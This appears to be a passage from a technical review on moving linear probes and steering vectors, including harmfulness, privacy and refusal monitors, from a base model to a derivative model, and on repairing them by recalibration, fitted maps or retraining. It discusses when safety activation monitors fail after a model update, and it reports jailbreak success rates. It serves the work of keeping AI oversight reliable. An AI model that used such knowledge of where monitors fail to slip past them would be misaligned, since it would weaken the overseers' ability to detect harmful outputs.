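| SlimPajama at peaks of 1.5, 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Data, tokens, no replay | Learning rate |
| Pile and SlimPajama at the same peak | Schedule, tokens | Change of data |
| German with 0%, 5% and 25% replay | Schedule, total tokens | Replay |
| Early and late checkpoints at a constant rate | Data, learning rate | Number of tokens |

The last comparison needs a run with a constant learning rate because a cosine schedule also lowers the rate between earlier and later checkpoints. The 405M model is close in size to Pythia 410M and was pretrained on the same corpus, so it probably has a usable sentiment direction. Truth and harmfulness directions may be harder to find in a model this small, and the 10-billion-parameter version would be better for that search.

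## Recalibrating, mapping or retraining a direction

When an old probe or steering vector works poorly on a derivative model, the right repair depends on how training changed the activations. The table lists the options from least to most effort.

| Repair | Data it needs | What it corrects | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Texts that lack the concept | Scores that have all shifted or grown | Rotation, added noise |
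| New steering strength | Neutral text | Longer or shorter activations | Rotation, later layers that no longer respond |
| Recentring and rescaling | The same unlabelled texts, run through both models | Shifts, and growth of single coordinates | Rotation |
| Fitted linear map | Thousands of unlabelled texts, run through both models | Any rotation, stretch or shift common to all texts | Changes that differ between texts, lost features |
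| Retraining | Labelled texts | Any change that leaves the concept linearly readable | Lost features |

### A new threshold or strength

To reset a threshold, run a set $N$ of texts without the concept through the derivative and score them with the old probe. Then place the threshold $\tau$ so that only a chosen share $q$ of them score above it:

$$\tau = \text{quantile}_{1-q}\,\{\,w \cdot x' + b \;:\; x' \in N\,\}$$

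For a harmfulness probe, $N$ can consist of ordinary requests, which are easy to collect. With 1,000 of them and $q = 5\%$, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Recalibrating the threshold corrects the kind of threshold shift described in "What geometry predicts for an old probe or steering vector", but not a rotation. In the round-cloud model, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 detects 57% of positive examples at a 5% false-alarm rate. After a 60° rotation, it detects only 23% at the same false-alarm rate, regardless of the old threshold.

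Some updates leave the old threshold usable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that the false-positive rate changed by no more than a factor of two between Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version. It also cites Das and Fioretto, who found lower probe accuracy at most layers for the same pair and advise recalibrating after model updates. Even so, an increase from 1% to 2% would add 1,000 false alarms to check for every 100,000 harmless requests.

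For a steering vector, the corresponding number is the strength $\alpha$. One way to reset it is to match the side effect on neutral text:

$$K(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\alpha(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_\alpha$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. The KL divergence is zero when the two agree. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used this measure in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* to compare steering vectors fairly. They tried six strengths on 200 sentences and interpolated between the strengths. Their reference push was 10% of the activation's length in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B but 1% in Gemma 3 12B, whose activations are far longer. Setting the strength as a fixed fraction of activation length, as suggested earlier, therefore doesn't always make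 two models comparable. For a derivative model, an experimenter could choose the $\alpha$ that gives the same $K$ as in the base model.

### Recentring and rescaling

The next repair converts each coordinate $j$ of the derivative's activation back to the base model's scale before the old probe reads it:

$$\tilde{x}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma'_j}\,(x'_j - \mu'_j)$$

The means $\mu, \mu'$ and standard deviations $\sigma, \sigma'$ come from running the same unlabelled texts through both models. If the texts differed, a change in topic or in the share of positive examples would look like a change in the model. The transfer results from Tsatsos show how old probes performed without this correction.

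The correction can also go into the directions themselves:

$$w_j \to \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma'_j}\,w_j \qquad\qquad v_j \to \frac{\sigma'_j}{\sigma_j}\,v_j$$

If a coordinate's spread triples, a steering vector's component along it has to triple too, and a probe's weight on it has to fall to a third of its old value.

### Carrying a direction through a fitted map

A rotation mixes coordinates, so undoing it takes a whole matrix. With activations $x_i$ and $x'_i$ of the same $n$ texts in the two models, ridge regression finds the map that minimises

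$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x'_i - A x_i - t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the entries of $A$ small when the data say little about them.

If the fit is perfect and $A$ is invertible, the rules from Yao and colleagues for steering vectors and probes, given earlier, follow directly. A steering vector is a displacement between two activations. Moving from $x$ to $x + v$ in the base model corresponds to moving from $Ax + t$ to $Ax + Av + t$ in the derivative, so the offset $t$ cancels and the new vector is $Av$. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score, and its score for a given text should stay the same. Substituting $x = A^{-1}(x' - t)$ into the old formula gives

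$$w \cdot x + b = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot x' + \big(b - (A^{-\top}w)\cdot t\big)$$

The new weights are $A^{-\top}w$, and the offset now matters because it moves the threshold.

Inverting a fitted $A$ is a bad idea because it greatly amplifies directions that $A$ has shrunk almost to zero. The usual solution is to fit a second regression in the opposite direction, $x \approx Bx' + s$, which gives the probe weights $B^{\top}w$. The two fitted maps aren't inverses. For example, if a coordinate in the derivative model equals the old one plus independent noise of the same variance, the forward slope is 1 but the backward slope is ½, because half the variance of the new coordinate is noise.

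### Maps between models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two maps between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, one in each direction. They trained the maps together on ordinary web text, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. As a first test, they ran text through the early layers of the 70M model, mapped the activations and finished the computation with the later layers of the 160M model. The loss was 3.99, compared with 3.14 for the 160M model alone and 3.60 for the 70M model alone, so the mapping lost a good deal of information.

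Probes transferred better. A probe trained on the 70M model and applied to mapped activations of the 160M model was about as accurate, on average over eight classification datasets, as one trained on the 160M model. Chen and colleagues also tested sparse probes, which read a few features from a learned dictionary instead of the whole activation. These transferred reasonably well except on two tasks, identifying programming languages and identifying human languages. Retraining the failed probes on the same mapped features restored their accuracy, so the map had kept the information and the fault was in the old probe weights. Sentiment is among the eight datasets and is not one of the failures they name, though they show results for individual datasets in graphs without giving the numbers.

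English web text contains little code or foreign-language text, which may be why the map handled both badly. The steering results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language and transferred them between the 2B and 9B models. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
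|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

Languages that are common in the web text tended to transfer better. If frequency is the cause, the text used to fit a map for Code Llama should include code and any special tokens at which the direction will be used. In French, the carried-over vector worked far better than the model's own, so a model's own vector can be a poor reference.

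Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also transferred steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, using a map fitted on 10 million tokens. On 13 two-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues' collection, they compared the 9B model's answers when steered with the transferred vector to its answers when steered with its own vector. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 and averaged 0.88.

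These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare answer scores question by question, so two vectors that had no effect would correlate perfectly, because both would leave the original answers unchanged. A better test in the same study used a refusal vector, which changed the larger model's refusals about as much as that model's own vector did, with 15 responses at each strength. Bello and colleagues also add the offset to the mapped vector, using $Av + t$ although the derivation gives $Av$. This adds the same $t$ to every concept's vector, so $v$ and $-v$ no longer map to opposite vectors.

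A derivative is an easier case than either of these in one respect. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths and start from separate random weights, so the map has to be fitted with no initial guess about which directions correspond. Code Llama inherited Llama 2's coordinates and layers, so the old direction is already a reasonable first guess. The ridge penalty could therefore be $\lambda\lVert A - I\rVert^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With little data, the map would then leave the old direction roughly unchanged instead of shrinking it towards zero.

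Mapping a direction to a derivative could be harder in another respect. The two Pythia models were trained on the same corpus, but Code Llama was trained further on mostly new material, so it may have gained features that Llama 2 lacks or lost some that Llama 2 has. Even if a mapped direction works, that doesn't show that the original direction would have worked without mapping.

### Maps after fine-tuning, and between unrelated models

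Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested maps between versions of the same model, which is closer to the case of a derivative. He trained safety probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them to the same models after compression or LoRA fine-tuning. After LoRA, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC and 14% fell below 0.70. These losses followed light fine-tuning, so a small number of training tokens does not guarantee that a probe is still safe to use.

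The losses depended heavily on the concept. Across all updates, including compression, 57% of probes for private information lost 0.05 or more, compared with 36% of those for harmfulness and 8% of those trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, so the small losses he found may understate what harmfulness probes generally lose.

Duan then used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from each updated model's activations back to the original's, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a follow-up grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair and the map repaired all of them. The privacy probes' AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of texts made the probes much worse, as did random rotations.

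Duan adds that no case required recalibrating the scores. But he judged repairs by AUC, which ordinary recalibration can't change, so the result doesn't show whether the old thresholds still worked after mapping.

Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which share no weights. They then carried truth and sentiment directions from each model to the other two. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUC, which means an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 if the receiving model's own probe scores 0.97. They kept less of the separation, 65% to 79%. Carried difference-of-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

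Part of the loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the truth and sentiment texts, so a good fit on neutral text doesn't guarantee a good fit on text where the concept occurs.

Code Llama probably lies somewhere between Duan's fine-tuned models and these unrelated ones. Maps carried truth and sentiment probes between models with no common ancestor, so they would probably work at least partly between Llama 2 and Code Llama on English text. This is an inference, and it is weaker for steering.

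### High cosines from random directions

The cosine between a carried direction and the derivative's own direction can be a misleading check on a map, as Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) show in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They fitted ridge maps between transformers and models of other architectures on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that even a random direction, once mapped, could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction. Unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

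An extreme case shows how this happens. If the fitting texts differ only in harmfulness, activations vary along a single direction $v$ in one model and $v'$ in the other, and the fitted map is proportional to $v'v^{\top}$. For any direction $r$,

$$(v'v^{\top})\,r = (v \cdot r)\,v'$$

The map sends any direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to $v$ to $v'$ or its opposite, giving a cosine of 1 or −1. Real prompts also vary in other ways, which weakens the bias towards whatever distinguishes the fitting texts but doesn't remove it. Fitting on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, reduces the problem.

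A carried direction should therefore face several controls:

- **Random directions.** Send many through the same map and report their cosines beside that of the concept direction.
- **Shuffled pairs.** Refit the map with each activation paired with one from a different text. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, this lowered the cosine from 0.95 to 0.17.
- **The unmapped direction.** Theirs had a cosine of only 0.01 with the target's, because the models were unrelated. In a derivative it may already be 0.8, and a map is worth using only if it improves on that.
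- **A behavioural test.** Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, using a direction carried from Llama. The success rate of jailbreak prompts fell from 97.0% to 28.5%. A random direction sent through the same map, with any component along the target's refusal direction removed, had no such effect.

For a probe, the behavioural test is simply its AUC on labelled examples that played no part in fitting the map.

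### Retraining on labelled examples

Retraining replaces the old direction with one computed from the derivative's own activations. Sadeghi and Becker use a formula that covers both probes and steering vectors:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma' + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta'$$

where $\Delta'$ and $\Sigma'$ are the derivative's difference of means and within-class covariance. A small $\lambda$ turns the direction away from noisy coordinates, and a very large one gives back the plain difference of means.

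The labels belong to the texts and not to the model. Anyone who still has the base probe's training texts can run them through the derivative and retrain without labelling anything new. Maps are mainly useful when those texts are unavailable, for example because the owner of a sensitive dataset released only the probe. (Concepts defined by a model's own behaviour, such as whether it knows an answer, do need fresh labels.)

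Retraining works well when there are plenty of labels. In a sample of 42 of Duan's cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A carried direction can be better when labels are very scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan gave both methods between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in the target model and tested them on a kind of harm absent from those prompts. The carried direction's AUC was 0.03 to 0.05 higher, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it detected 74% of harmful prompts, compared with 63% for retraining. It also drew on many more labels from the source model, as someone with an old probe could. It did no better than retraining on kinds of harm that the labelled prompts included.

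A retrained probe shouldn't automatically be used as a steering vector. In all three of Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best truth and sentiment probes came from a fairly small $\lambda$, while the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. For truth, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when their side effects were equal. Calculating both the probe and the difference of means from the same labelled activations takes very little compute.
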